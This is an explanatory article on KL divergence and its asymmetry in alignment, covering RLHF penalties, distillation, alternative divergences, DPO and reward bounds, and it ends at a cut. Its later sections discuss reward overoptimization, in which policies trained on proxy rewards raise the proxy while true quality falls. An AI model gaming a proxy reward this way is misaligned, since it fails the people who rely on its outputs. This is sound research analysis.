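# KL divergence in AI alignment: why it is the default and what its asymmetry costs

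## KL divergence, its two directions and the main alternatives

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler defined it in 1951, generalizing Claude Shannon's notion of entropy. It is often used in AI alignment because many of the field's problems, such as measuring how much a round of training has changed a model's behaviour, involve comparing two distributions.

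A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Multiplying these probabilities for all the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. Two models given the same prompt therefore define two distributions over the same set of responses.

Alignment researchers compare distributions in at least four settings.

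Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments, and compares the model with a reference distribution, typically the same model before RLHF. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual objective as the average reward minus a multiple of KL(trained model||reference).

Distillation trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher", which is usually larger. At each position in a text, it compares the two models' probabilities for the next token.

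A causal model describes what happens when someone intervenes on a system, and abstraction error measures how well a coarse causal model stands in for a detailed one. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) compares the result of intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying with the result of simplifying first and then intervening in the coarse model.

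Quantilization is a proposal for limiting how hard an AI agent optimizes. The agent picks an action at random from the top fraction q of a reference distribution, ranked by a utility function (a score for how good each action is). The reference distribution, which might describe what a person would do, is the baseline for comparing the agent's choices.

### The definition, worked through for two outcomes

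For distributions P and Q over outcomes x, the definition is

KL(P||Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P/Q) over outcomes drawn from P, measured in nats if the log is natural. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the average is weighted by P, swapping P and Q generally gives a different number.

Reverse KL is KL(trained model||reference), averaged over the trained model's samples. Forward KL is KL(reference||trained model), averaged over samples from the reference. In distillation, the teacher is the reference.

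Suppose an agent either commits some harmful act or does not. P gives the act probability 0.01 and Q gives it 0.0001. Then

KL(P||Q) = 0.01 ln(0.01/0.0001) + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.9999) ≈ 0.0461 − 0.0099 ≈ 0.036 nats,

KL(Q||P) = 0.0001 ln(0.0001/0.01) + 0.9999 ln(0.9999/0.99) ≈ −0.0005 + 0.0100 ≈ 0.0095 nats.

In both lines, the probabilities that the two distributions give the harmful act differ by a factor of 100. The first line weights that difference by 0.01 and the second by 0.0001, so it almost vanishes in the second. If P is the trained model and Q the reference, training has made the act 100 times more likely, and reverse KL reflects this more strongly than forward KL. If training has instead made the act 100 times less likely, the labels swap and forward KL is larger.

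If Q instead gives the act zero probability, the first term of KL(P||Q) becomes 0.01 ln(0.01/0), which is infinite, as it would be for any nonzero probability under P. KL(Q||P) remains finite at about 0.010, because an outcome with Q(x) = 0 contributes nothing to an average over Q. A reverse KL penalty therefore rules out anything the reference never does, while a forward KL penalty rules out dropping anything the reference sometimes does. Language models normally give every token nonzero probability, so in practice the penalty tends to be large rather than infinite.

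### Covering and mode-seeking

The same asymmetry determines how a model M fits a target T that it cannot match exactly. Forward KL is Σ T(x) log(T(x)/M(x)), and its terms grow large wherever T has probability and M has almost none. Minimizing it spreads M over all the outcomes that are likely under T, which is why forward KL is called "mode-covering" (a mode is a peak of a distribution). Reverse KL is Σ M(x) log(M(x)/T(x)), and its terms grow large wherever M has probability and T has almost none. An outcome that M never produces adds nothing to the sum, however common it is under T. M can therefore concentrate on one peak and miss the others, which is why reverse KL is called "mode-seeking".

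Suppose a target distribution over three outcomes in a row has two peaks, with probability 0.6 on the left, one in a million in the middle, and the remaining 0.4 on the right. The model can have only one peak, so its middle probability cannot fall below both neighbours. Minimizing forward KL gives the model (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), while minimizing reverse KL gives roughly (0.998, 0.001, 0.001). If left and right are two good answers to a question and the middle is a garbled blend of them, the forward fit produces the garbled answer a fifth of the time, and the reverse fit almost never produces the right-hand answer. Forward KL is 0.28 nats for the forward fit and 2.1 for the reverse fit, while reverse KL is 2.3 nats for the forward fit and 0.51 for the reverse fit.

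*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves that when the target's peaks do not overlap at all, a model that copies one peak perfectly has a reverse KL of exactly −log w, where w is that peak's share of the target. With shares of 0.6 and 0.4, this is 0.51 nats for the larger peak and 0.92 nats for the smaller, so copying the larger peak gives the lower reverse KL. The value for the larger peak is the same whether the other 40% of the target is one peak or fifty. If the model copies its chosen peak imperfectly, the misfit adds to −log w, so copying a smaller peak well may give a lower reverse KL than copying a larger one badly.

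Reverse KL tends to be mode-seeking, but not always. Both directions have the same minimum, M = T, whenever the model can represent the target. Reverse KL equals −Σ M(x) log T(x) minus the model's entropy (the average of −log M(x), a measure of how spread out the model is). Minimising the first term draws the model towards the target's most likely outcomes, while the entropy term spreads it out. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, observe that when the target is nearly flat, the first term hardly varies, so the entropy term dominates and the model spreads out. In their small simulated language model, reverse KL left the student (the model) more spread out than its teacher (the target) once the teacher was diffuse enough or the student had too many contexts to learn. On average, they did not see this in full-sized language models.

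### The main alternatives

Total variation is the plainest of the other measures:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

The total variation distance, TV(P, Q), equals the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event. In the example, that event is the harmful act, and the difference is 0.01 − 0.0001 = 0.0099. If a reward always lies between 0 and 1, its averages under P and Q differ by at most TV(P, Q). Some authors leave out the factor of ½ in the definition, so published constants differ.

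The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, M = (P + Q)/2:

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P||M) + ½ KL(Q||M).

The midpoint M gives the harmful act probability 0.00505. The two KLs to M are 0.0019 and 0.0046, and their average, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.0032. Neither KL can be infinite, as *Metrization of powers of the Jensen-Shannon divergence* (2023) points out, because M gives nonzero probability to every outcome that has nonzero probability under either distribution. If Q gives the act zero probability, the Jensen-Shannon divergence rises only to 0.0035. It never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

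Chi-squared goes the other way and magnifies large ratios:

χ²(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) (P(x)/Q(x))² − 1.

In the example, χ²(P||Q) is 0.98 and χ²(Q||P) is 0.0099, so they differ by a factor of about 99, while the two KL divergences differ by a factor of less than 4. The gap is larger for χ² because it squares the probability ratio of 100, whereas KL takes its logarithm.

These measures belong to one family. An f-divergence takes a convex function f with f(1) = 0 and averages it over Q:

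D_f(P||Q) = Σ Q(x) f( P(x)/Q(x) ).

Setting f(t) = t log t gives KL(P||Q), and f(t) = −log t gives KL(Q||P). Chi-squared comes from (t − 1)², total variation from ½|t − 1|, and Jensen-Shannon from ½[t log t − (1 + t) log((1 + t)/2)]. The choice of f determines how heavily the divergence penalizes each ratio t and whether it has an upper limit. *f-Divergence Inequalities* (Sason and Verdú, 2015) restates Igor Vajda's result that the upper limit of an f-divergence is f(0) plus the limit of f(t)/t as t grows. This sum is ½ + ½ = 1 for total variation and infinite for KL and chi-squared.

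Rényi divergence has a dial, called its order α:

D_α(P||Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(x)^α Q(x)^(1−α).

As α approaches 1 this becomes KL. At order 2 it is log(1 + χ²), and at order infinity it is the log of the largest ratio P/Q over all outcomes. For the harmful act the values are 0.036, 0.68 and 4.6, the last being ln 100. Raising α never lowers the divergence, and it gives more weight to the outcome with the largest ratio and less to typical outcomes. The order makes no difference, however, when P is Q restricted to some set of outcomes, with the probabilities scaled up to sum to one. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012) show in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* that the divergence of P from Q is then −log of the set's probability under Q. A quantilizer that keeps exactly the top fraction q of its reference distribution is an example, so its divergence from the reference is −log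 q at every order.

None of the measures so far depends on what the outcomes are. If someone relabels the harmful act as "says hello", every number above stays the same. The Wasserstein distance does depend on it, because it starts from a cost c(x, y) for turning outcome x into outcome y:

W(P, Q) = the minimum, over all ways of pairing draws x from P with draws y from Q, of the average c(x, y).

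Turning Q into P means moving 0.0099 of probability from the harmless outcome to the harmful one, so the distance is 0.0099 times the cost per unit of probability moved. A cost of 1 gives 0.0099, which equals the total variation, and a cost of 1,000 gives 9.9. A designer can make the distance reflect how serious an act is, but someone has to set the costs, and the distance is useful only if those costs are well chosen.

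*Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (Na, Na and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the point with a model that describes a picture of a small cat. The reference model puts most of its probability on "cat", one trained model puts most on "kitten", and another puts most on "table". KL divergence is infinite for both trained models, and Jensen-Shannon divergence rates them equally far from the reference. Wasserstein distance, calculated here using how similar the words are in meaning, is smaller for the "kitten" model.

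### How the measures relate

Pinsker's inequality connects KL to total variation:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √( KL(P||Q) / 2 ).

A small KL therefore guarantees that no event's probability has changed much. Total variation is symmetric, so the bound holds for either direction of KL, and we can use whichever is smaller. In the example, KL(P||Q) gives a limit of 0.13 and KL(Q||P) a limit of 0.069, both well above the true 0.0099. Above 2 nats the right-hand side exceeds 1 and the inequality becomes useless. A companion bound, TV² ≤ 1 − exp(−KL), always stays below 1, but at 10 nats it permits a total variation of 0.99998, which is too close to the maximum of 1 to be useful. Although the first bound is called Pinsker's inequality, Sason and Verdú note that no such inequality appears in Pinsker's own work. They credit the proof to Imre Csiszár and Kullback, with J. H. B. Kemperman a little later.

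Total variation gives no general upper bound on KL divergence. If P gives the harmful act a probability of 0.01 and Q gives it 10⁻⁵⁰, the total variation is about 0.01, but KL(P||Q) is 1.1 nats and grows without limit as Q's probability approaches zero.

A metric, or distance in the strict sense, must be symmetric, be zero only for identical distributions, and satisfy the triangle inequality, d(P, R) ≤ d(P, Q) + d(Q, R). The inequality guarantees that the total error in a chain of approximations is at most the sum of the errors at each step. KL violates it, as Gibbs and Su (2002) note in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics*. The Jensen-Shannon divergence also violates it, but *Lectures on Entropy. Part I* (2018) proves that its square root, the Jensen-Shannon distance, satisfies it. Rényi divergence of order infinity satisfies the triangle inequality because it is the logarithm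 of the largest probability ratio, and the largest ratios along a chain can at most multiply. It is still not a metric, because it is not symmetric.

| Measure | From P to Q in the example | From Q to P | Symmetric | Upper limit | Metric | Depends on a distance between outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.036 | 0.0095 | No | None | No | No |
| Total variation | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | Yes | 1 | Yes | No |
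| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | Yes | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 | No | No |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.057 | 0.057 | Yes | √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83 | Yes | No |
| Chi-squared | 0.98 | 0.0099 | No | None | No | No |
| Rényi, order infinity | 4.6 | 0.010 | No | None | No | No |
| Wasserstein | 0.0099 × cost | 0.0099 × cost | Yes, if the cost is | The largest cost | Yes, if the cost is | Yes |

### When the direction stops mattering

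When two distributions are close enough, the two KLs agree to second order, and each is about half of chi-squared. For example, if Q gives the harmful act probability 0.0099 instead of 0.0001, with P still at 0.01, both KLs are about 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ nats and differ by less than half a percent. Zucchet and Linderman conclude that in distillation, a student that starts near its teacher and can match it learns the same way under either direction.

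Sason and Verdú's theorem requires P and Q to be close in the sense that the largest ratio P/Q approaches 1, so a small total variation is not enough. In the original example, the total variation is under 1%, but the largest ratio is 100 and KL(P||Q) is 3.82 times KL(Q||P). Sason and Verdú also give an upper bound on how many times larger one KL can be than the other for a given largest P/Q. When the largest P/Q is 100, the bound is 3.83, so a single rare act is enough to produce almost the greatest asymmetry possible for that ratio.

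## Why KL is the usual choice: mathematical and practical reasons

Several theorems single out KL divergence, but each depends on assumptions that hold in only some alignment uses. KL is also convenient because the best policy under a KL penalty is easy to write down, and calculating the penalty takes little compute.

### Code length and maximum likelihood

A code that stores a stream of outcomes compactly gives common outcomes short codewords and rare outcomes long ones. If the outcomes follow Q, the ideal length for outcome x is −log Q(x). If they actually follow P, a code designed for Q averages −Σ P(x) log Q(x), called the cross-entropy, while a code designed for P averages only the entropy, −Σ P(x) log P(x). The difference is KL(P||Q), the average extra length per outcome from designing the code for the wrong distribution.

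In the earlier example, P gives the harmful act probability 0.01 and Q gives it 0.0001. Q's code uses 9.2 nats for the act and P's code uses 4.6, so Q's code is 4.6 nats longer once in every hundred outcomes. It is about 0.01 nats shorter for each of the other ninety-nine, so the average excess is the 0.036 nats per outcome calculated earlier.

The coding interpretation requires one of the two distributions to be the source of the outcomes. In RLHF the source is the trained model, so reverse KL is the average number of extra nats needed to store its responses in a code built for the reference model. This explains what a nat is, but it gives little reason to penalize KL, because nobody doing RLHF is trying to compress text.

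The link to maximum likelihood matters more in practice. If D is the distribution that produced the training data, the average log-probability that a model M gives the data is

Σ D(x) log M(x) = −entropy(D) − KL(D||M).

The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing KL(D||M). In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert uses this identity to describe supervised fine-tuning as forward KL minimization. It holds because the logarithm splits D(x) and M(x) into separate terms, and the term with the unknown D(x) can be dropped. Total variation combines D(x) and M(x) inside an absolute value, and Jensen-Shannon combines them inside a logarithm, so neither can be minimized using only the model's scores on the data.

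Maximum likelihood therefore supports forward KL for pretraining and for imitating a teacher's text, but not the RLHF penalty, which uses reverse KL.

### The logarithmic score

A scoring rule assigns a forecaster a loss after an outcome occurs. It is "proper" if a forecaster who believes P minimizes their expected loss by announcing P. It is "local" if the loss depends only on Q(x), the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome x that occurred. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Information Measures* (Csiszár, 2008) gives the classical result that, with three or more outcomes, the only local proper loss is −log Q(x), up to rescaling and adding a constant. Under this loss, a forecaster who believes P but announces Q expects to lose KL(P||Q) more than if they had announced P.

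The squared loss (1 − Q(x))² is local, but it rewards dishonesty. A forecaster who believes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) minimizes their expected loss by reporting about (0.71, 0.14, 0.14).

Locality is easier to give up than properness. The Brier score, for example, is proper but not local, because it also depends on the probabilities of outcomes that did not happen. A developer could use it to train a language model on next-token prediction, where the full distribution is available. Scoring whole responses nearly requires a local rule, because nobody can list the probability of every response that did not occur. The theorem does not apply to the RLHF penalty, because there is no forecast and no outcome to score it against.

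### The chain rule

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Averaging the log-ratio over responses from P gives the chain rule:

KL(P||Q) = the average, over responses y from P, of Σₜ KL( P(·|y₍<t₎) || Q(·|y₍<t₎) ),

where y₍<t₎ is the text before token t. The KL between two models' responses is exactly the expected sum of the KLs between their next-token distributions. The preceding text has to come from P. Adding up next-token reverse KLs on text that the reference wrote gives some other quantity.

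KL adds up over independent choices, unlike total variation. Suppose a model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.5 and 0.5, and the reference uses 0.6 and 0.4. The KL of the model from the reference is 0.0204 nats, and the total variation is 0.1. Over two such independent choices, KL doubles to 0.0408 nats, but total variation rises only to 0.11. Over a thousand, KL is 20.4 nats, but total variation can't reach the corresponding sum of 100 because its maximum is 1. Jensen-Shannon divergence also has an upper limit, so it isn't additive either.

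Wasserstein distance has no fixed upper limit, but it can still break the rule. Suppose two models write two-word responses in which the second word always copies the first, and changing a word counts as a distance of 1. If the next-word distance is 0.1 for the first word, it is 0 for the second, so the two add up to 0.1. But turning one model's responses into the other's means changing both words in a tenth of them, so the distance between responses is 0.2.

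Csiszár credits PL. Kannappan and C. T. Ng with proving that the chain rule nearly determines the divergence measure. A measure must be KL, up to a constant factor, if it obeys the chain rule (which Csiszár calls recursivity), does not depend on how three outcomes are ordered, satisfies a mild smoothness condition, and gives zero for two identical fair coins. Additivity over independent components is not enough to single out KL, because Rényi divergence of every order is also additive.

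Language models fit the setting well, since they produce text in steps and normally give every token some probability. The debatable assumption is that a difference at some point in a response should be weighted by the probability that P reaches that point, as the chain rule does. If the trained model enters a dangerous line of text once in a million responses, any difference from the reference after that point gets a weight of one in a million. Someone worried about rare disasters may reject this weighting, even if it is acceptable for judging average behaviour.

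### Axioms for updating a distribution

Another group of theorems concerns inference. Someone has a prior guess Q and learns certain averages of the true distribution, such as that its mean is 3. Many distributions usually fit, so they need a rule for choosing one. Shore and Johnson, in *Axiomatic Derivation of the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, required that the answer be unique, that it not depend on the coordinates used, and that it be the same whether independent systems, or separate subsets of a system's states, are treated separately or jointly. They concluded that the rule must be to choose, from the distributions that fit, the P with the smallest KL(P||Q).

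*Why Least Squares and Maximum Entropy?* (Csiszár, 1991) derives the same rule from different axioms, which the 2008 survey restates. The table applies these axioms to RLHF, with the reference model as the prior guess.

| Axiom | What it requires | Does RLHF fit? | An alternative that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularity | One answer, which changes continuously with the constraints and equals the prior if the prior already fits | Yes, at the exact optimum | Total variation, which often leaves ties |
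| Locality | The answer within one group of outcomes depends only on the prior and the constraints for that group | Only if similarity between responses is irrelevant | Wasserstein |
| Transitivity | Updating on some constraints and then on a stricter set gives the same answer as updating on the stricter set at once | Roughly, if each round of training reaches its optimum | Jensen-Shannon, forward KL |
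| Weak scaling | If the only news is the combined probability of two outcomes, their ratio stays the same | Yes, if the designer trusts the reference's proportions | Wasserstein |

In RLHF, getting the most reward for a given reverse KL is the same problem as getting the least reverse KL for a given average reward, and a fixed average reward is the kind of constraint the axioms cover. The axioms and RLHF also use KL in the same direction, with the new distribution first and the old one second.

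The choice of KL(P||Q) over forward KL depends mostly on transitivity. Csiszár shows that regularity, locality and weak scaling leave a family of f-divergences, which includes both Jensen-Shannon and forward KL. Adding transitivity leaves only KL(P||Q). Developers have some reason to want transitivity if they train in several rounds, using each result as the next reference, but little reason if they train only once.

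The theorems assume that the constraints are facts about the true distribution, as they are in inference. This premise is harder to defend in RLHF than the axioms are. There, the constraint is a target for a proxy reward, which may be wrong, and the designer chooses the model's behaviour rather than discovering it. The theorems cover how to incorporate correct information while changing the original distribution as little as possible, so they don't apply to a faulty reward.

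Korbel and Jizba (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, challenge the uniqueness claim. They argue that Shore and Johnson's axioms allow a one-parameter family of measures, a considerably wider class than people had thought. Csiszár recalls that Claude Shannon gave axioms for entropy but considered them unnecessary to the theory, and thought the measure's real justification was its usefulness. Csiszár agrees. By that standard, the results on coding and likelihood, which are mostly about forward KL, matter more than the axioms.

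### A formula for the best policy

The most useful property of the RLHF penalty is a convenience. Let P be the trained model, Q the reference, r(y) the reward for response y, and β the weight on reverse KL in the RLHF objective. Putting the reward and the penalty under one average gives

E_P[r] − β KL(P||Q) = −β Σ P(y) log( P(y) / (Q(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ).

The expression Q(y) exp(r(y)/β) is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to 1. Dividing it by its sum, Z, makes it one:

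P*(y) = Q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

The objective then becomes β log Z − β KL(P||P*). The first term does not depend on P, and KL is zero only when the distributions match, so the best policy is P*. P* is the reference with each response reweighted by the exponential of its reward.

Suppose a faulty reward model gives the harmful act a reward of 1 and everything else 0, and the reference policy commits the act with probability 0.0001. With β = 1, the best policy commits it with probability 0.00027. With β = 0.1, the act's weight is e¹⁰, about 22,000, and the probability rises to 0.69. If the reference policy never commits the act, the best policy never does either, for any β.

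*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that maximizing reward under a hard limit on reverse KL has a unique optimum of the same form. If another model within the limit has a reward ε below the optimum's, its KL from the optimum is at most ε/β, where β is the KL penalty weight that yields the same optimum. Different training methods that nearly reach the best reward within the limit must therefore produce similar models.

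### The Bayesian reading

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the reference as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the real explanation of the penalty. For example, if the reward is the log-probability that a text is inoffensive and β = 1, P* is the reference's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Training is variational inference, a standard method that approximates a Bayesian posterior, here P*, by minimizing a KL divergence. This KL runs from the trained model to P*, not to the reference, and that direction tends to be mode-seeking.

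*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) interprets the penalty the same way. The reward counts as near-certain evidence when the penalty is weak and produces only a modest update when it is strong. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof of the equivalence, which it notes was already known in control-as-inference research.

Korbak and colleagues point out that, without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single best response, or splits it among ties, even if the reward and exploration are perfect. They note that nobody wants a language model that can say only one thing. They also observe that maximizing reward without KL leads to degenerate text, while a method that minimizes KL but isn't equivalent to reinforcement learning works well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimizes a divergence.

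That argument supports using a divergence but doesn't determine which one. The successful method that Korbak and colleagues cite, generative distributional control, minimizes forward KL to its target. The Bayesian interpretation also depends on treating the reward as a log-likelihood, and reward models' outputs rarely have that meaning. Practitioners still have to choose β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on such choices. The account also doesn't explain why reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in results that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

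### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, turned the formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log( P*(y)/Q(y) ) + β log Z.

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes it too expensive to calculate. But reward models usually learn from comparisons, and the standard Bradley-Terry model of preferences uses only the difference between two rewards. It gives the probability that people prefer y₁ to y₂ as σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Z depends on the prompt and not on the response, so it cancels:

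Pr(y₁ preferred) = σ( β log( P*(y₁)/Q(y₁) ) − β log( P*(y₂)/Q(y₂) ) ).

A developer can put the model being trained in place of P* and adjust it to predict people's recorded choices, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of y₁ and halved that of y₂. The implied difference in reward is then 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the predicted chance that people prefer y₁ is 53%. In tests by Rafailov and colleagues on models of up to 6 billion parameters, this method matched or beat ordinary RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue.

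### What the alternatives do to the optimum

Other divergences also allow this cancellation. For an f-divergence with a smooth f, the best policy satisfies f′(P(y)/Q(y)) = (r(y) − λ)/β, where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With KL, λ becomes the factor 1/Z, but with Jensen-Shannon it stays inside the formula and usually has to be found numerically. Subtracting one response's equation from another's still removes λ, so preference optimization can work with Jensen-Shannon too. However, Jensen-Shannon lacks KL's simple reweighting formula and the Bayesian interpretation that follows from it.

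A total variation penalty gives a much cruder optimum. Moving a unit of probability adds β to the penalty wherever it goes, even to a response that the reference never gives. Any response whose reward is more than β below the best one's so loses all its probability to the best response, while responses with rewards closer to the best keep their original probability. This can allow much of the collapse that Korbak and colleagues set out to explain. Under a Wasserstein penalty, all the probability at each response x moves to the response y with the highest r(y) − βc(x, y). This can keep responses close in meaning to the originals, but it doesn't reweight them gradually by reward.

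### Estimating the penalty

Reverse KL averages over the trained model's own responses, which reinforcement learning already produces along with their log-probabilities under that model. Running the reference model on the same text gives its log-probabilities, and Lambert describes the rest of the calculation as a sum over tokens and a subtraction. The result can be included directly in the reward for each response.

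Total variation is nearly as easy to estimate as KL. It is the average, over the trained model's responses, of 1 − Q(y)/P(y) with negative values set to zero. But it saturates on long responses. If a typical response is 50 nats more likely under the trained model than under the reference, the estimate is already almost exactly 1, and it hardly changes at 500 nats. Jensen-Shannon divergence also saturates, and half of it is an average over the reference's responses, which requires extra sampling or reweighting. Wasserstein distance can't be computed from log-probabilities alone, because it also depends on a chosen distance between responses.

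### How the penalty became a habit

KL penalties reached language models from control theory. In *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009) built on Emanuel Todorov's 2007 work. They took a system's uncontrolled behaviour as the reference and penalised control by its KL divergence from that reference. They deliberately considered only problems of this form, because the best control is then an exponential reweighting of the reference, which existing inference methods can compute or approximate. The penalty is infinite if control allows a move that has zero probability under the reference, and this made physical sense because such moves were impossible. With a language model, however, a response that is very unlikely under the reference may simply be better than what the reference model usually writes.

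Trust-region methods brought in KL for a different purpose. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, wanted each training step to improve the policy, and proved the bound

η(new) ≥ L(new) − (4εγ/(1 − γ)²) × TV².

Here η is the policy's true expected reward, and L is an estimate of it based on the situations the old policy encounters. TV is the largest total variation between the old and new policies in any situation, ε is the largest amount by which an action is better or worse than the old policy's average, and γ is the discount on future rewards. The theorem uses total variation, but the paper then replaces TV² with KL, which is never smaller, so the bound becomes looser.

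With γ at 0.99 and ε at 1, the coefficient is 39,600, so a total variation of just 0.01 subtracts about 4 from the guaranteed reward. Schulman and colleagues found that such a penalty would force very small steps, so they put a fixed limit on KL instead. Limiting KL in every situation was impractical, so they limited its average, a further departure from the theorem. *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) later derived a performance bound for the average version, again using total variation.

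Their KL runs from the old policy to the new one, the opposite of the RLHF penalty. The proof works in either direction because Pinsker's inequality holds for both. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) relies on this to use KL(new||old). *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) writes the constraint in total variation and presents KL as an alternative that Pinsker's inequality justifies. These arguments do not explain a KL penalty towards a fixed reference, because the old policy in a trust region is only the model from the previous step.

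In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) applied KL control to a pretrained sequence model. They trained a network on melodies, then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory while staying close to the original network. They did not trust hand-written rewards to capture what makes music good, and they wanted varied output. Rewarding notes only for their probability under the original network would have favoured a single best melody. Subtracting the new model's log-probability as well turned the reward into a KL penalty and kept the model stochastic. Listeners rated the new melodies as more pleasing than the original network's, and the method also raised the share of valid molecules in a chemistry task. They compared their method with the original network and with training on the reward alone. These comparisons test whether a KL penalty helps, but not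 whether another penalty would work better.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, followed them when applying RLHF to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They trained on the reward r(y) − β log(P(y)/Q(y)) and gave several reasons for the second term. It keeps the output varied and close to text that the reward model can score reliably. In the style tasks, it also keeps the text coherent and on topic, qualities they had not asked the human judges to assess. Runs with the same β could end at very different KLs, so in some experiments they adjusted β automatically to reach a chosen KL.

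These are good reasons to stay close to the reference, but nearly all of them would also apply to other measures of closeness. The KL penalty was standard by 2022, yet Korbak and colleagues wrote that its motivation was "not widely understood". Some recent recipes have dropped the penalty.

### Is the asymmetry a defect?

Some people object to the search for a symmetric replacement. They argue that KL should be asymmetric because it measures the loss from modelling a true distribution with a false one, and the two play different roles. Anyone who wants KL to be symmetric is probably using it for a purpose it wasn't designed for.

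The usual reply is that many distributions are subjective. If P and Q are two people's degrees of belief, neither is the "true" one, so it is unclear whose probabilities should weight the average.

The scoring result partly answers this reply. KL(P||Q) is the extra loss that someone who believes P expects from announcing Q instead of P, whether or not P is true. KL therefore needs only a distribution to weight outcomes by, and many alignment problems provide one. In RLHF, the trained model is the one that will act, so weighting by its behaviour counts each departure from the reference model as often as it will happen. In pretraining, the weights come from the data.

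Having a point of view does not always determine which direction of KL to use, though. Abbas, Cadenbach and colleagues, in *A Kullback–Leibler View of Maximum Entropy and Maximum Log-Probability Methods*, trace two existing methods of inference to the asymmetry of KL. With a uniform reference Q, minimizing KL(P||Q) means choosing the P with the highest entropy, while minimizing KL(Q||P) means choosing the P with the highest average log-probability across all outcomes. The two methods can choose different distributions under the same constraints. In distillation, there are likewise reasons to weight by what the teacher would write and reasons to weight by what the student would write. If two forecasters have equal standing, there may be no reason to prefer either direction, and a symmetric measure makes sense.

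## Theorems on KL penalties when the reward is wrong

The formula for the best policy assumes that the reward is correct, but in RLHF the reward is a proxy. Let V be the true reward (how good a response is), U the proxy reward that training maximizes, and X = U − V the error. As before, P is the trained model and Q the reference. A designer who keeps KL(P||Q) small hopes that V will rise with U, or at least not fall far. Whether it does depends mostly on the tails, meaning how often the reference model produces responses with extreme values of U, V or X.

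### The square-root bound

The previous section rewrote the RLHF objective as β log Z − β KL(P||P*), where Z is the average of exp(r/β) under the reference. KL is never negative, so for any policy P and any β > 0,

E_P[r] ≤ β KL(P||Q) + β log Z.

Suppose the reward is sub-Gaussian under the reference, which roughly means that extreme rewards are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, if m is the average reward under the reference, the log of the average of exp((r − m)/β) is at most σ²/(2β²) for every β. Applying the inequality to r − m gives

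E_P[r] − E_Q[r] ≤ β KL(P||Q) + σ²/(2β).

This holds for every β, so we can choose the one that makes the right-hand side smallest, σ/√(2 KL(P||Q)). The result is

E_P[r] − E_Q[r] ≤ σ √( 2 KL(P||Q) ).

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, proves this bound for RLHF and points out that no training algorithm can exceed it. A policy 2 nats from the reference can gain at most two standard deviations of reward, and gaining four takes at least 8 nats. If the reward is exactly normal, the best policy reaches the bound.

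The bound accounts for the square-root pattern that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022, which the Bayesian reading left unexplained. In a better-known experiment, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) optimized policies against proxy reward models and scored them with a "gold" reward that stood in for human preferences. As the policies moved away from the reference, the proxy reward rose roughly with the square root of KL, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. They called this overoptimization. The bound accounts for the growth in proxy reward but not for the fall in gold reward.

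The square-root bound fits the proxy curve but doesn't explain the fall in the gold one. To explain the fall, Mroueh also assumes that the proxy overestimates the true reward by a growing amount as the policy moves away from the reference. The upper limit on the true gain is then σ√(2 KL(P||Q)) − δ KL(P_V||Q), where P_V is the best policy for the true reward and δ measures the overestimation. The subtracted term can eventually outgrow the square root. This reproduces the shape of the gold curve, but mainly because the assumption already includes the decline.

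The square-root bound is more useful when applied directly to the true reward V, because it limits losses as well as gains. If V is sub-Gaussian under the reference with scale σ_V, a policy at a given KL from the reference can lower the average of V by at most σ_V √(2 KL), however bad the proxy is. At 0.02 nats, that is a fifth of σ_V. The guarantee fails if the reference has a small chance of doing something catastrophically bad, since V then has a heavy lower tail.

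Forward KL gives a bound of the same form, σ_P √(2 KL(Q||P)), but σ_P describes the reward's tails under the trained model. Nobody knows those tails before training, and the penalty is supposed to control them.

### Heavy tails

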